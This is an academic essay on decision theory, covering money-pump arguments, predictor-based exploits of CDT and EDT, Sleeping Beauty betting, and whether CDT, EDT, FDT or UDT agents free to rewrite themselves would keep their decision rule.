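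Bales is more sympathetic than Thornley to the money-pump argument for completeness. He treats preferences as dispositions to choose, because he wants a model that predicts what a system will do, while Thornley is more concerned with whether the system will really decide by maximising expected utility. Bales suspects that the argument succeeds for his purpose, though he does not defend this in detail.

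Even a successful pump may not tell us much about what capable agents will be like. Gustafsson's argument requires only that a pump be possible, and he says explicitly that he is not trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. The academic with three contracts, for example, loses money only if she meets a dean who knows her preferences, and she can stop after one round. Gustafsson cites evidence that people do not let others pump them continually, and he takes this as a sign that they revise their preferences and so have learned the argument's lesson. But they may have learned only part of it, since an agent could repair the preferences that had cost it money and keep equally cyclic ones that nobody had exploited.

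Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments give some reason to expect advanced AI to pursue goals consistently. This force is weaker than a guarantee, and its strength probably depends on the agent's surroundings. A trading system with cyclic preferences between assets would soon lose money if it faced skilled opponents every day, so its developers would have good reason to remove the cycles. They would have much less reason to care whether it violated independence in lotteries it never entered. High capability therefore seems to require an agent to avoid only the money pumps it is likely to meet, which is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility everywhere.

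Money pumps of this kind also cannot be used to choose between EDT, CDT and FDT. Where each theory gives an answer, it assigns a number to every available act and ranks the acts by those numbers, so its rankings are complete and transitive. EDT and CDT agents rank the two acts in Newcomb's problem in opposite orders, but neither has circular preferences. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about tastes in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. There are at least six consistent ways to rank pizza toppings, and a person with any of them would avoid paying to trade in circles.

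Bales likewise sets aside the debate between EDT and CDT because he considers it largely independent of his subject. He does mention Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that the argument for expected utility fails under a particular rival to both theories. To separate EDT, CDT and FDT, a sure loss would have to arise in a situation where they disagree, such as one involving a predictor. Wells's game comes close, but the EDT agent pays to avoid seeing the light only because a predictor controls it.

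## Losses a predictor can arrange

A CDT agent misses the million in Newcomb's problem, but it still leaves with $1,000, and nobody profits from its choice. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a game in which a seller who can predict a CDT agent makes money from it on average, even though the agent could walk away without losing anything. Few agents should expect to meet Newcomb's predictor, but a seller like this has a reason to look for CDT agents.

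### The adversarial offer

Two boxes, B1 and B2, are for sale at $1 each. The buyer may buy one of them or neither, but not both. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him to leave. Both believe that her prediction has a 75 per cent chance of being right, and he has no coin or other random device whose results she cannot foresee. His gains and losses are:

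| | She predicted B1 | She predicted B2 | She predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy B2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A CDT agent reasons that he cannot change yesterday's prediction. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the probabilities he gives to her having predicted B1, B2 and neither. B1 is full unless she predicted B1, so its chance of being full is p₀ + p₂. The chance for B2 is p₀ + p₁. The three probabilities add up to 1, so

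(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀ ≥ 1

At least one of the two chances must therefore be ½ or more. He values that box at ½ × $3 = $1.50 or more, at least $0.50 above its price, so he buys a box whatever he believes about the prediction.

But whichever box he buys, there is a 75 per cent chance that the seller predicted his choice and left that box empty. On average he gets 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 for his dollar, a loss of $0.25. An EDT agent makes this calculation before choosing and buys nothing. The CDT agent reaches the same result only after he has paid, when the purchase has become part of his evidence.

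If the seller is right with probability *a*, her average profit on a sale is

$1 − (1 − a) × $3 = $(3a − 2)

With a $3 prize, the seller breaks even at an accuracy of two-thirds and profits above it. A less accurate seller can offer a smaller prize, because a CDT agent will buy whenever the prize is more than $2. If she is right 60 per cent of the time, any prize between $2 and $2.50 works. With $2.20, the buyer values at least one of the boxes at $1.10 or more, and she makes an average of $1 − 0.4 × $2.20 = $0.12 a sale. Some prize works at any accuracy above one half, which is the accuracy she would get by guessing at random which box he will buy, so Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that a CDT agent must be completely unpredictable to be safe.

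### Paying to avoid the sale

So far the buyer loses money only on average, and EDT and CDT differ on how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier stage that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. She has not tried to predict whether the buyer will accept this offer, and he cannot commit on Monday to what he will choose on Tuesday.

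On Monday, the CDT agent treats his Tuesday choice like any other future event. He expects to buy a box that has a 75% chance of being empty, which gives him an expected loss of $0.25, so he pays the $0.20. That loss is certain, and he could have avoided it by refusing both offers.

The seller doesn't need private knowledge, because someone else could make the prediction, fill the boxes and give them to her closed, so that she knew no more about their contents than the buyer. A buyer who followed EDT on Monday, but knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday, would also pay.

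### Ratifiability and deliberation

Some defenders of CDT say that an agent should choose only ratifiable options. An option is ratifiable if CDT still ranks it best once the agent is sure she will choose it. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing passes this test. In the adversarial offer, no option passes, so the test can't guide the buyer's choice. If he is sure he will take B1, he thinks B2 is the better purchase, and vice versa. If he is sure he will buy neither, he thinks both boxes are probably full, so buying one looks better than declining.

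Deliberational CDT, which draws on work by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, describes how an agent might reason in such unstable cases. The standard example is Death in Damascus. Death tells a woman that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, but he has already decided where to go, based on a reliable prediction of her choice. The more she leans towards one city, the more likely she thinks Death is to be there, and the better the other city looks.

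In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, she values her life at $1,000, fleeing costs $1, and she begins 90 per cent confident that she will stay. By CDT's formula, staying is then worth $100 and fleeing $899. This makes her more confident that she will flee, and therefore that Death is in Aleppo, so she recalculates. She repeats this until she is 50.05 per cent confident that she will stay. At this equilibrium, the two options have equal value, so her beliefs stop changing.

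Defenders of CDT disagree about how much this equilibrium matters. Frank Arntzenius holds that a rational person must always be in it. James Joyce argues that an agent must use all the free information her deliberation provides, which leads her to the equilibrium, and that she may then pick either option. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, thinks rationality requires neither. On his view, CDT's advice is always correct relative to the agent's beliefs at the time, and she may stop deliberating before she reaches equilibrium if continuing would take too much time or effort.

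None of these views protects the buyer from a seller who can foresee his final choice. When deliberation reaches an equilibrium, all the options still open must have equal value. By the buyer's estimate, one box is always worth at least $0.50 more than it costs, while buying neither is worth nothing, so buying neither cannot be one of those options. He ends up indifferent between the two boxes and buys one. Stopping early doesn't help, because some box looks profitable whatever he believes.

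In *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) finds the same pattern in a similar game, the Frustrater. The agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that together contain $100. If the predictor expected her to take a box, he put the $100 in the other one, and if he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. Ordinary deliberational CDT rules out the envelope, but Solomon points out that a version that weights risk as Buchak proposed does not. With the weighting *p*² and a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time, the agent ends her deliberation about 85 per cent confident that she will take the envelope.

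The same weighting helps much less in the adversarial offer. If a box has a chance *p* of being full, its risk-weighted value net of the price is −$1 + *p*² × $3, which is zero when *p* is about 58 per cent. If the seller is 75 per cent accurate and the errors are evenly spread, the buyer ends his deliberation only about 5 per cent confident that he will buy neither box. A more cautious buyer would decline more often, but this protection depends on his attitude to risk, so it is not a general defence of CDT.

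Schwarz gives a different causalist reply in *More troublesome sequential choices*. He thinks an option should maximise expected utility at the moment of choice, so the buyer cannot rationally settle on either box, or on neither, and should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer has an even chance of getting the full box and makes an average profit of $0.50. The buyer then has no reason to pay on Monday and does better than an EDT agent.

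If the seller can foresee how the buyer's deliberation will end, Schwarz accepts that there is no equilibrium. He suggests that declining is intuitively better than buying a box, or perhaps that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options. This avoids the conclusion that CDT recommends a loss, but it leaves a predictable agent without a rule for choosing. An engineer building such an agent would have to add a rule to CDT, and whether the seller could profit would depend on that rule.

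### Randomising

A buyer who chooses between the boxes by tossing a coin that the seller cannot predict makes an average profit of $0.50. But a CDT agent never strictly prefers to toss the coin, because the agent values the toss at the average of the two boxes, which cannot be more than the value of the better box. A CDT agent who thinks the boxes are equally good could toss the coin, but could just as well take whichever box comes first in the alphabet and so remain predictable.

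Arif Ahmed turned this indifference into a separate objection to CDT. Suppose Death perfectly predicts the woman's choice between Damascus and Aleppo, both cities are free to reach, and she can pay $1 for a coin whose result Death cannot foresee. Without the coin she is certain to die, and with it she has an even chance of surviving. But if she values survival at $1,000, then by CDT's calculation at least one city is always worth $500 or more, while using the coin is worth $499, so she refuses to buy it.

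Solomon defends being indifferent to the coin when it is free. Death is either in the city the agent has in mind or not, so her chance of dying if she goes there is already 1 or 0. The coin would make her chance of dying ½, which is better if Death is there and worse if he is not. This is a fair statement of CDT's view, but it leaves out that she knows she will die if she chooses for herself. Someone who thinks this knowledge should affect her decision will not find the defence convincing.

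The seller can also adapt to buyers who randomise. She could leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will toss a coin. This may fail, because a buyer who expects her to have predicted a toss will think both boxes are empty and keep his dollar. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore imagine a seller who watches the buyer and empties the boxes if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing then causes him to lose his dollar, so CDT rules it out, and he is back in the original game.

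Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that a seller who can detect a mental coin toss is no less realistic than one who can predict a deliberate choice. They also describe more complicated schemes that do not require this ability. Randomising therefore works against some sellers, but it does not make CDT safe in general.

### Rejecting or excusing the case

A defender of CDT could deny that anyone can predict a true CDT agent. This is hard to maintain for a deterministic computer program, because a seller with the source code can run it and see what it will do. If no such program could follow CDT, CDT would be of no use to a large class of possible agents. People are also somewhat predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds against people.

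Another reply is that CDT was never meant for such cases and so shouldn't be judged by them. Oesterheld and Conitzer find little to dispute in this reply, but they doubt that many decision theorists will want to adopt it. The game closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT's advantages, and people would still want a theory that gives good advice to predictable agents.

The most direct reply is that a predictable loss need not show irrationality. CDT's defenders already accept that an agent may judge the same act differently at different times. For example, she would pay to commit to one box before Newcomb's prediction is made, but takes both afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this example because she loses her causal influence over the opaque box in between. But she loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made the prediction before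 either choice. Her view changes only because CDT treats a present choice differently from a future one.

Schwarz makes the strongest case for excusing a predictable loss when he discusses a game devised by J. Dmitri Gallow. The agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next one, and an invoice for $100 in the third.

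Suppose the agent takes A. If she is going to swap, the predictor expected her to end up with B, so A contains the bill for $100 and B is empty. If she is going to keep A, then A is empty and B contains $100. In both cases, B is worth $100 more than A, so paying $60 to swap leaves her $40 better off than keeping A. A CDT agent therefore always swaps and finishes $60 poorer. An EDT agent keeps her first box and breaks even.

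Schwarz replies that the game is rigged against CDT agents. The predictor foresees who will swap, so EDT agents pick empty boxes while CDT agents pick boxes containing bills. The CDT agent does as well as he can from a worse position. This is the same as the opportunity defence of two-boxing, and it should persuade anyone who accepted that defence. It works less well for the adversarial offer, where the CDT agent could have kept all his money on Monday and Tuesday by saying no.

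### Changing CDT

Some modified versions of CDT do better. For example, an agent could follow on Tuesday whatever plan CDT would have chosen on Monday. He would then refuse the $0.20 offer, because paying it is worse than refusing both offers. But the original game has only one choice, so there is no earlier plan to follow and he still buys a box.

It is also unclear how early the plan should start. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she follows the plan that looked best on Thursday, she takes one box. If she had no decision to make on Thursday, her first choice would come after the scan, and she would take both boxes. It would be odd for an unrelated choice about a peppermint to change how many boxes she takes.

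A more promising idea is to let the buyer use several sets of probabilities at once, including one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is. If he judges each option by the probabilities that make it look worst, he buys neither box. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because that gets him $1,000 more whatever the probabilities are. This version keeps the core of CDT and avoids the seller's trap, but it gives up the idea that an agent should maximise expected utility using a single set of beliefs.

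Some philosophers want to remove the instability, so that CDT's advice no longer changes as the agent makes up her mind. Gallow argues in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* that no plausible theory can be stable in this way and also keep Savage's Sure Thing Principle, which is closely related to the independence axiom. A stable theory may therefore face the money pump against agents who violate independence.

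### The termite letter

EDT has its own problem with predictors. In a case from *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An accurate predictor who never lies finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

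- She has no termites and will pay.
- She has termites and will not pay.

The letter explains this rule. The case is usually called XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of the two". In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects that this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail, since the predictor did not put the termites there.

Suppose the predictor is perfect and she receives the letter. If she pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000. If she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. An EDT agent therefore pays. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying has no effect on whether there are termites. If *t* is the chance of termites, they compare:

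- Pay: *t* × (−$1,001,000) + (1 − *t*) × (−$1,000)
- Refuse: *t* × (−$1,000,000)

Refusing is $1,000 better whatever the value of *t*.

To see the effect of EDT's policy, suppose 1 per cent of houses have termites, and compare 1,000 homeowners who would pay with 1,000 who would refuse.

| | Infested houses | Letters sent | Total paid to the predictor | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | 10 | 990, all to houses without termites | $990,000 | $10,990 |
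| Would refuse | 10 | 10, all to houses with termites | $0 | $10,000 |

Both groups have the same number of infestations. Being willing to pay only changes who gets the letters, and it costs each person who is willing an average of $990. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives an earlier version, in which an AI system that trades shares sees a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who has read the system's source code can demand money whenever there is no scandal, or 99.6 per cent of the time.

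Among people who receive the letter, those who pay never have termites and those who refuse always do, as a defender of EDT can point out. But this comparison leaves out everyone who didn't get a letter. Anyone who argues for EDT from average winnings across all players of Newcomb's problem needs a reason to count only letter recipients here.

### Sure losses without a predictor

EDT agents do not consider the letter a sure loss, because they think that refusing would be far worse. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, gives a series of bets that causes them a loss they do consider sure. It builds on a puzzle about memory loss, in which Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wakes only on Monday, and if it lands tails, she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday.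 "Halfers" think that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of ½, and "thirders" think ⅓.

Christopher Hitchcock had already proposed bets that exploit halfers. On Sunday, Beauty can pay 15 for a bet that returns 30 on tails. At each awakening, she can pay 10 for a bet that returns 20 on heads. If she accepts every bet, she loses 5 however the coin lands. A halfer who follows CDT thinks each bet is fair, and a small change to the payoffs would make her strictly prefer to accept.

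A halfer who follows EDT avoids this loss because she takes accepting the second bet as evidence that she accepts it at every awakening, so she expects to lose 20 on tails and gain only 10 on heads. Rachael Briggs proved that halfers who follow EDT and thirders who follow CDT are safe from all bets of this kind. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), which defends the halfer view, responds to Hitchcock's bets by arguing that CDT is unsuitable for the problem.

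Conitzer noticed that Briggs's proof assumes Beauty has the same information whenever she wakes. In his version, she wakes on both days and sees the colour of her room. One coin makes Monday's room white or black. A second coin makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. The bets are:

- **Bet 1**, on Sunday, costs 20 and returns 42 if Tuesday's room is grey.
- **Bet 2**, each time she wakes in a white or black room, costs 24 and returns 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour.

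| | Tuesday grey | Tuesday opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +22 | −20 |
| Bet 2 on Monday | −24 | +9 |
| Bet 2 on Tuesday | not available | +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Both CDT and EDT agents accept Bet 1, which is worth an average of 1. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. Three possibilities remain, and halfers and thirders should agree that they are equally likely: white then grey, white then black, and black then white. The chance that the second coin landed on "opposite" is therefore ⅔. The theories value Bet 2 as follows:

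- CDT: ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 24 = −2
- EDT: ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = +4

The EDT agent counts a gain of 18 because accepting in a white room is strong evidence that she also accepts in a black one. She accepts in both rooms and loses 2 for certain. According to Conitzer, her mistake is to count bets in black rooms from a biased sample. Being in a white room rules out the sequence of black then grey, which is the only one where accepting in a black room would cost her money.

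Beauty could avoid the loss by refusing to treat her choice in one room as evidence about her choice in the other. Conitzer finds this unreasonable. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right. Beauty might also know from a brain examination that the colour of a room does not influence her decisions. The argument still works if she is only 99 per cent confident that she would choose the same way in both rooms.

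The bookmaker does not need to know more than Beauty either. He could sleep and lose his memory along with her and still offer the right bets. Memory loss isn't essential, since two people who think exactly alike could wake in separate rooms and bet from a shared account. Conitzer is more cautious about whether a joint loss would show that either person was irrational. He notes that the argument does not seem to apply when an act is evidence about a lesion or a predictor, so a defender might keep a version of EDT restricted to those cases.

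In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe a simpler case of wasted money. John's captors toss a coin and will torture him if it lands tails. He sees a light in each of two rounds, and forgets the first round before the second. The light has a 90 per cent chance of being red if the coin landed tails, and a 10 per cent chance if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red regardless of the coin.

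John knows that he always makes the same choice when he sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, red means a 90 per cent chance of torture. If he pays, red is weaker evidence of torture, because this might be the second round, in which case he may have rigged the light himself. In a version that Isaacs and Levinstein calculate in full, his chance of torture given that he pays is about 86.7 per cent. Under EDT, he should therefore pay, although paying only makes the red light a less reliable sign of torture, and people who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't.

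### Replies on behalf of EDT

One reply is a version of the tickle defence. Simon Huttegger has developed an account of deliberation on which EDT and CDT can come to agree, and *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) extends this approach to unstable problems. For example, if the homeowner already knows how she is inclined to respond, she may learn nothing new about termites from paying. But the more closely EDT follows CDT, the more an agent who uses it risks buying a box in the adversarial offer.

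Isaacs and Levinstein argue that this reply fails in John's case, because the evidence that matters in each round is the choice he actually makes, and no feeling he has beforehand can replace it.

Requiring ratifiability has a similar drawback. Refusing is the only ratifiable response to the termite letter, because it is $1,000 better whether or not the house has termites. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that the requirement would plausibly also stop John from paying, but they are sceptical of it because it sometimes forbids every option, as in the adversarial offer. Ordinary EDT handles that case easily by buying nothing.

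### Whether FDT and UDT escape

FDT gives the profitable answer in both main cases. In the adversarial offer, an FDT agent treats the seller's prediction as depending on the output of her own decision procedure. She expects to lose $0.25 by buying either box, so she buys neither and has no reason to pay on Monday. When she receives the termite letter, she reasons that her procedure affects whether the letter comes but not whether there are termites, so she refuses to pay. She also buys Ahmed's coin.

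These answers are clear only because the cases specify what depends on her procedure. FDT still has no general method for working that out. *Cheating Death in Damascus* adds that FDT has no full account of when two different procedures are similar enough to vary together. The paper treats Death's prediction as depending on the agent's procedure even if Death only looks her up in a reliable appointment book. But if Newcomb's predictor uses only eye colour, an FDT agent ignores the correlation and takes both boxes.

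An intermediate case is a seller whose 75 per cent accuracy comes from some hidden trait that influences the buyer's choices. An FDT agent who decided that this prediction did not depend on her own decision procedure would make the same calculation as a CDT agent, buy a box and lose $0.25 on average. If she decided that the prediction did depend on her procedure, she would decline. FDT does not yet determine which answer is correct, so its good record is partly due to the choice of test cases.

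Conitzer's bets show that updating matters too. An agent who updates, and assumes that one procedure determines her choice in both rooms, would calculate the same +4 as the EDT agent and lose money. An updateless agent evaluates the policy of always accepting Bet 2 from the standpoint she had before the experiment. The policy gains 18 or loses 24 with equal probability, an average of −3, so she refuses the bet. UDT avoids this loss as long as the agent can tell which of her choices are linked.

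### What greater capability changes

A more intelligent agent may be harder to predict, but intelligence doesn't guarantee this. The seller needs to predict the agent better than chance, and she can do that with a copy of its code even if she is much less intelligent than the agent. An agent that keeps its code secret, or has a source of randomness that nobody can observe, is safer than a more intelligent one that runs on someone else's computer.

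Understanding the trap is not enough to protect a CDT agent. The buyer already understands it fully on Monday, which is why he pays to avoid the seller. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), which looks for such weaknesses in highly capable AI, describes a CDT agent playing an unwinnable game again and again. Experience would not correct this, because the buyer can know the seller's record exactly and still value one of the boxes at $1.50. Foresight does give him a reason to avoid the seller when doing so costs less than $0.25. A capable agent might therefore keep CDT and lose very little, unless it often met sellers it could not avoid.

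Knowledge helps an EDT agent more. If the homeowner has had a reliable inspection, paying gives her no further evidence about termites, so she has no reason to pay. The predictor can exploit her only while he knows something important that she does not, and only if she trusts him. An agent that was better informed than everyone around it would rarely be in that position. Conitzer's bets would still work if the agent lost its memory or had copies, because they require only that it be uncertain about its own situation and that someone be willing to offer them.

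An agent with no capable rivals might never meet anyone able to arrange these losses. Either ordinary CDT or EDT could then survive at any level of intelligence, which is what the weak version of decision-theoretic orthogonality requires. Among skilled predictors, an agent loses by using ordinary CDT if others can read it, and by using EDT if others know more about it. FDT and UDT avoid these losses when it is clear what depends on the agent's procedure, but a more capable agent would still have to work that out in every other case.

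## What an agent free to rewrite itself would become

A CDT agent that understands the adversarial offer will pay to avoid it. If it could rewrite its own code before the seller made her prediction, it would have the cheaper option of becoming an agent that never buys a box. It would then no longer follow CDT. A decision theory is reflectively stable if an agent that follows it and is free to rewrite itself would keep it.

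On the usual account, such an agent considers the programs it could install, works out the expected utility of installing each one, and installs the best. It has to do this with the theory it already has. For an agent with theory *T*, the value of a successor *r* is

V(r) = Σ P<sub>T</sub>(o if I install r) × U(o)

where the subscript means that the agent interprets "if" as *T* does. The theory is stable if no successor scores higher than the agent would by leaving itself alone.

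An agent free to rewrite itself would usually keep its final goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives three conditions under which it would: the agent judges possible futures by its current utility function, it can predict how a change would affect its later behaviour, and the function does not itself reward changing. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) models an agent whose every action can also rewrite how it will choose later, and proves that a designer could build such an agent so that it never does this.

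A CDT agent can meet all three conditions and yet discard CDT. It still wants money, but finds that another decision rule would get it more. This happens when someone reads the agent's code and responds to it, because the code then has effects besides those of the acts it produces.

### A CDT agent at noon

Suppose that at noon a CDT agent can install any program it likes, and that it will play Newcomb's game twice that afternoon, each time with $1,000 in the transparent box and possibly $1,000,000 in the opaque one. The early predictor scanned the agent at 11 a.m. and has already decided whether to put the $1,000,000 in her box, while the late predictor will scan it and decide at 1 p.m. Each has a 99 per cent chance of correctly predicting the agent's final choice, including any effect of a rewrite.

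Let *p* be the probability it gives at noon to the early box being full. By CDT's formula, the possible successors are worth:

| Early game | Late game | Value to a CDT agent at noon |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | *p* × $1,000,000 + $990,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | *p* × $1,000,000 + $11,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | *p* × $1,000,000 + $991,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | *p* × $1,000,000 + $12,000 |

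Nothing the agent installs at noon can affect the early box, so *p* is the same in every row, and taking both boxes in that game always adds $1,000. The late predictor will scan the new program, so installing one that takes a single box will probably cause him to put in the million. The best successor, called Son-of-CDT, therefore takes both boxes in the early game and one box in the late game.

The early predictor could foresee this at 11 a.m., so she has probably left her box empty. On average, the agent wins $11,000 from the early game and $990,000 from the late one, $1,001,000 in total. A CDT agent that could not rewrite itself would average $22,000 in total, and an FDT agent $1,980,000.

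In an online argument about a similar case, one commenter saw no reason for the agent to include an exception for predictions made before the rewrite, since the predictor would have foreseen the rewrite. The reply was that, by CDT's calculation, the exception earns an extra $1,000. An agent that took the predictor's foresight into account would not be following CDT.

The commenter's view is right if the agent has fewer options, for example if it can only install FDT or leave itself alone. FDT takes one box in each game and CDT takes two, so FDT scores $978,000 higher by CDT's own standard. The CDT agent would also install FDT if writing the exception cost more than $1,000. The agent becomes Son-of-CDT when it can specify its successor's behaviour in detail at little cost.

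### What Son-of-CDT leaves unrepaired

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* gives the general rule that a CDT agent able to rewrite itself at time *t* will become an agent that always does what would have looked best by a causal calculation made at *t*. It will do well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after *t* and badly in those that began earlier.

Arbital's *Son of CDT* explains that any further agents the successor builds also treat the moment of the original rewrite as special. If Son-of-CDT could rewrite itself again at 3 p.m., it would keep noon as its starting time. Moving the starting time to 3 p.m. would make it take both boxes from the predictor who scanned it at 1 p.m., which is a mistake when judged from noon. Son-of-CDT is therefore reflectively stable, even though CDT is not.

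The same pattern appears when an agent is about to play a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a version in which mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player and mutual defection 1. Before the copying, a CDT agent will rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2. If it misses that chance and gets another after the copying, it will decline, because rewriting itself can no longer affect the copy and CDT therefore favours defecting. The agent's preferences do not change, but fewer things depend causally on its choice after the copying.

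In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld points out a larger gap. A CDT agent may reason in much the same way as agents in distant parts of the universe that it can never affect. Oesterheld concludes that self-modification would not generally lead the CDT agent to cooperate with them, since no rewrite will influence them.

An opponent can also exploit problems that began before the rewrite. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a researcher who can release a computer virus that will cost him and a wealthy AI system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million to deactivate it. He will release the virus only if he is confident the system will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT system will pay, since $100 million is less than $150 million. If it foresees this before anyone has its code, it will rewrite itself to refuse, and the researcher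 will have no reason to release the virus.

In the harder version, called retro blackmail, the researcher already has a copy of the original code, but the system can still rewrite itself before he decides. If the system would use this chance to become a refuser, he could discover that by running the code, and would leave the system alone. But a CDT system treats what the copy does as independent of its own choice. If the copy refuses, there will be no virus whatever the real system does, and if the copy pays, the virus will come and refusing will cost the real system an extra $50 million. So it does not become a refuser. If it were certain that the copy would pay, it would even spend $49 million to stop someone else from making the change.

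### An EDT agent at noon

An EDT agent treats its choice of successor as evidence about both predictions. If it installs a program that takes one box in the early game, the early predictor probably foresaw this and filled her box. The EDT agent's figures at noon are:

- One box in both games: $990,000 + $990,000 = $1,980,000
- One box in one game, both boxes in the other: $990,000 + $11,000 = $1,001,000
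- Both boxes in both games: $11,000 + $11,000 = $22,000

An ordinary EDT agent takes one box in each game anyway, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

The result changes if all the boxes are transparent. An EDT agent that sees a full box takes everything, and the predictors can usually foresee that. At noon, before seeing any of the boxes, the agent knows this and expects about $11,000 a game. If it installs a program that leaves the $1,000 behind, it expects about $990,000 a game. It therefore rewrites itself for both games, including the one in which the predictor has already acted.

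Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, uses a case like this to compare agents who can bind themselves, or irrevocably commit to a future act. An EDT agent who can bind herself before she sees the boxes will end up rich. A CDT agent with the same ability can still end up poor in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem if the predictor made the prediction before she was born.

An EDT agent's successor also has a blind spot, but it depends on what the agent knew when it chose the successor rather than on what that choice could cause. If the agent had already seen the early box by noon, it would learn nothing more about the contents from its choice of successor, and it would install a program that took both boxes in that game. Similarly, before any termite letter comes, an EDT homeowner would rewrite herself to refuse to pay, since being willing to pay costs her $990 on average.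 Once she has the letter, she would see refusal as evidence of termites and would no longer want to make the change.

### Counterfactual mugging and the wish to bind

Counterfactual mugging separates the effects of new information from most other reasons to rewrite oneself. An agent that binds itself before the toss to pay the $100 on heads, and so earns the $10,000 on tails, expects to gain

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

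CDT and EDT agents both refuse once they see heads, but at noon both would want to bind themselves if the predictor were going to examine them that afternoon. If the predictor had already examined them at 11 a.m., only the EDT agent would want to bind itself. It would want to even if the coin had already landed, as long as it had not learned the result.

Oesterheld argues that an agent free to rewrite itself would not bother to bind itself case by case, because it could adopt a general rule of responding to each new piece of information as it would have wanted to beforehand. That rule would make it updateless about everything it learned from then on.

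In another of Oesterheld's cases, the harmful information is about other people. Twenty people who think alike each receive a letter. Replying "C" gives each of the others $2, and replying "D" gives the sender $5. If everyone sends C, each gets 19 × $2 = $38, and if everyone sends D, each gets $5. An EDT agent would normally send C, because her choice is evidence about the others' choices. But as she goes to post her reply, a postal worker who is nearly always right tells her that 18 of the others will send D. Her choice is now almost no further evidence about theirs, so she changes her reply to D. The others hear similar predictions and do the same. If she had bound herself to C before speaking to the postal worker, she could have expected the others to do so too.

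Agents may also want to bind themselves when nobody predicts them and they learn nothing unexpected. Meacham discusses a case devised by Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, ever faster, over two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses 10. Accepting any single piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, so both CDT and EDT tell her to take it, assuming she does not treat one choice as evidence about the rest. She therefore takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after the first hundred pieces, she would get almost all the apple's value and avoid the loss.

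Capable agents may rarely go on updating in the ordinary way. One commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* considers an agent that expects its future self to act against its current preferences. It does not want to fix a detailed plan now, because its future self will have more computing power. The commenter thinks it should make itself updateless instead, and that most agents in the universe will probably descend from agents that did this or were updateless from the start. Others doubt that real agents work this way. If minds are collections of habits that happened to be useful, they may adopt a few commitments, such as a readiness to retaliate, without becoming updateless in general.

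### Why a UDT agent would keep UDT

A UDT agent already does what it would have bound itself to do, so it seems to have nothing to gain from rewriting itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) turns this idea into several theorems, which it presents as preliminary sketches.

The simplest theorem concerns the version of UDT that chooses a complete policy at once. It assumes that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's utility depends only on its outward behaviour. Under that assumption, no policy with a rewrite can be better than every policy without one, because each policy with a rewrite has an equally good counterpart without one. For example, if one policy has a robot alter its circuits with a soldering iron and then act as the new circuits dictate, another has it only pretend to use the soldering iron and then do the same things by choice. The robot's outward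 behaviour is the same under both policies, so its utility is too.

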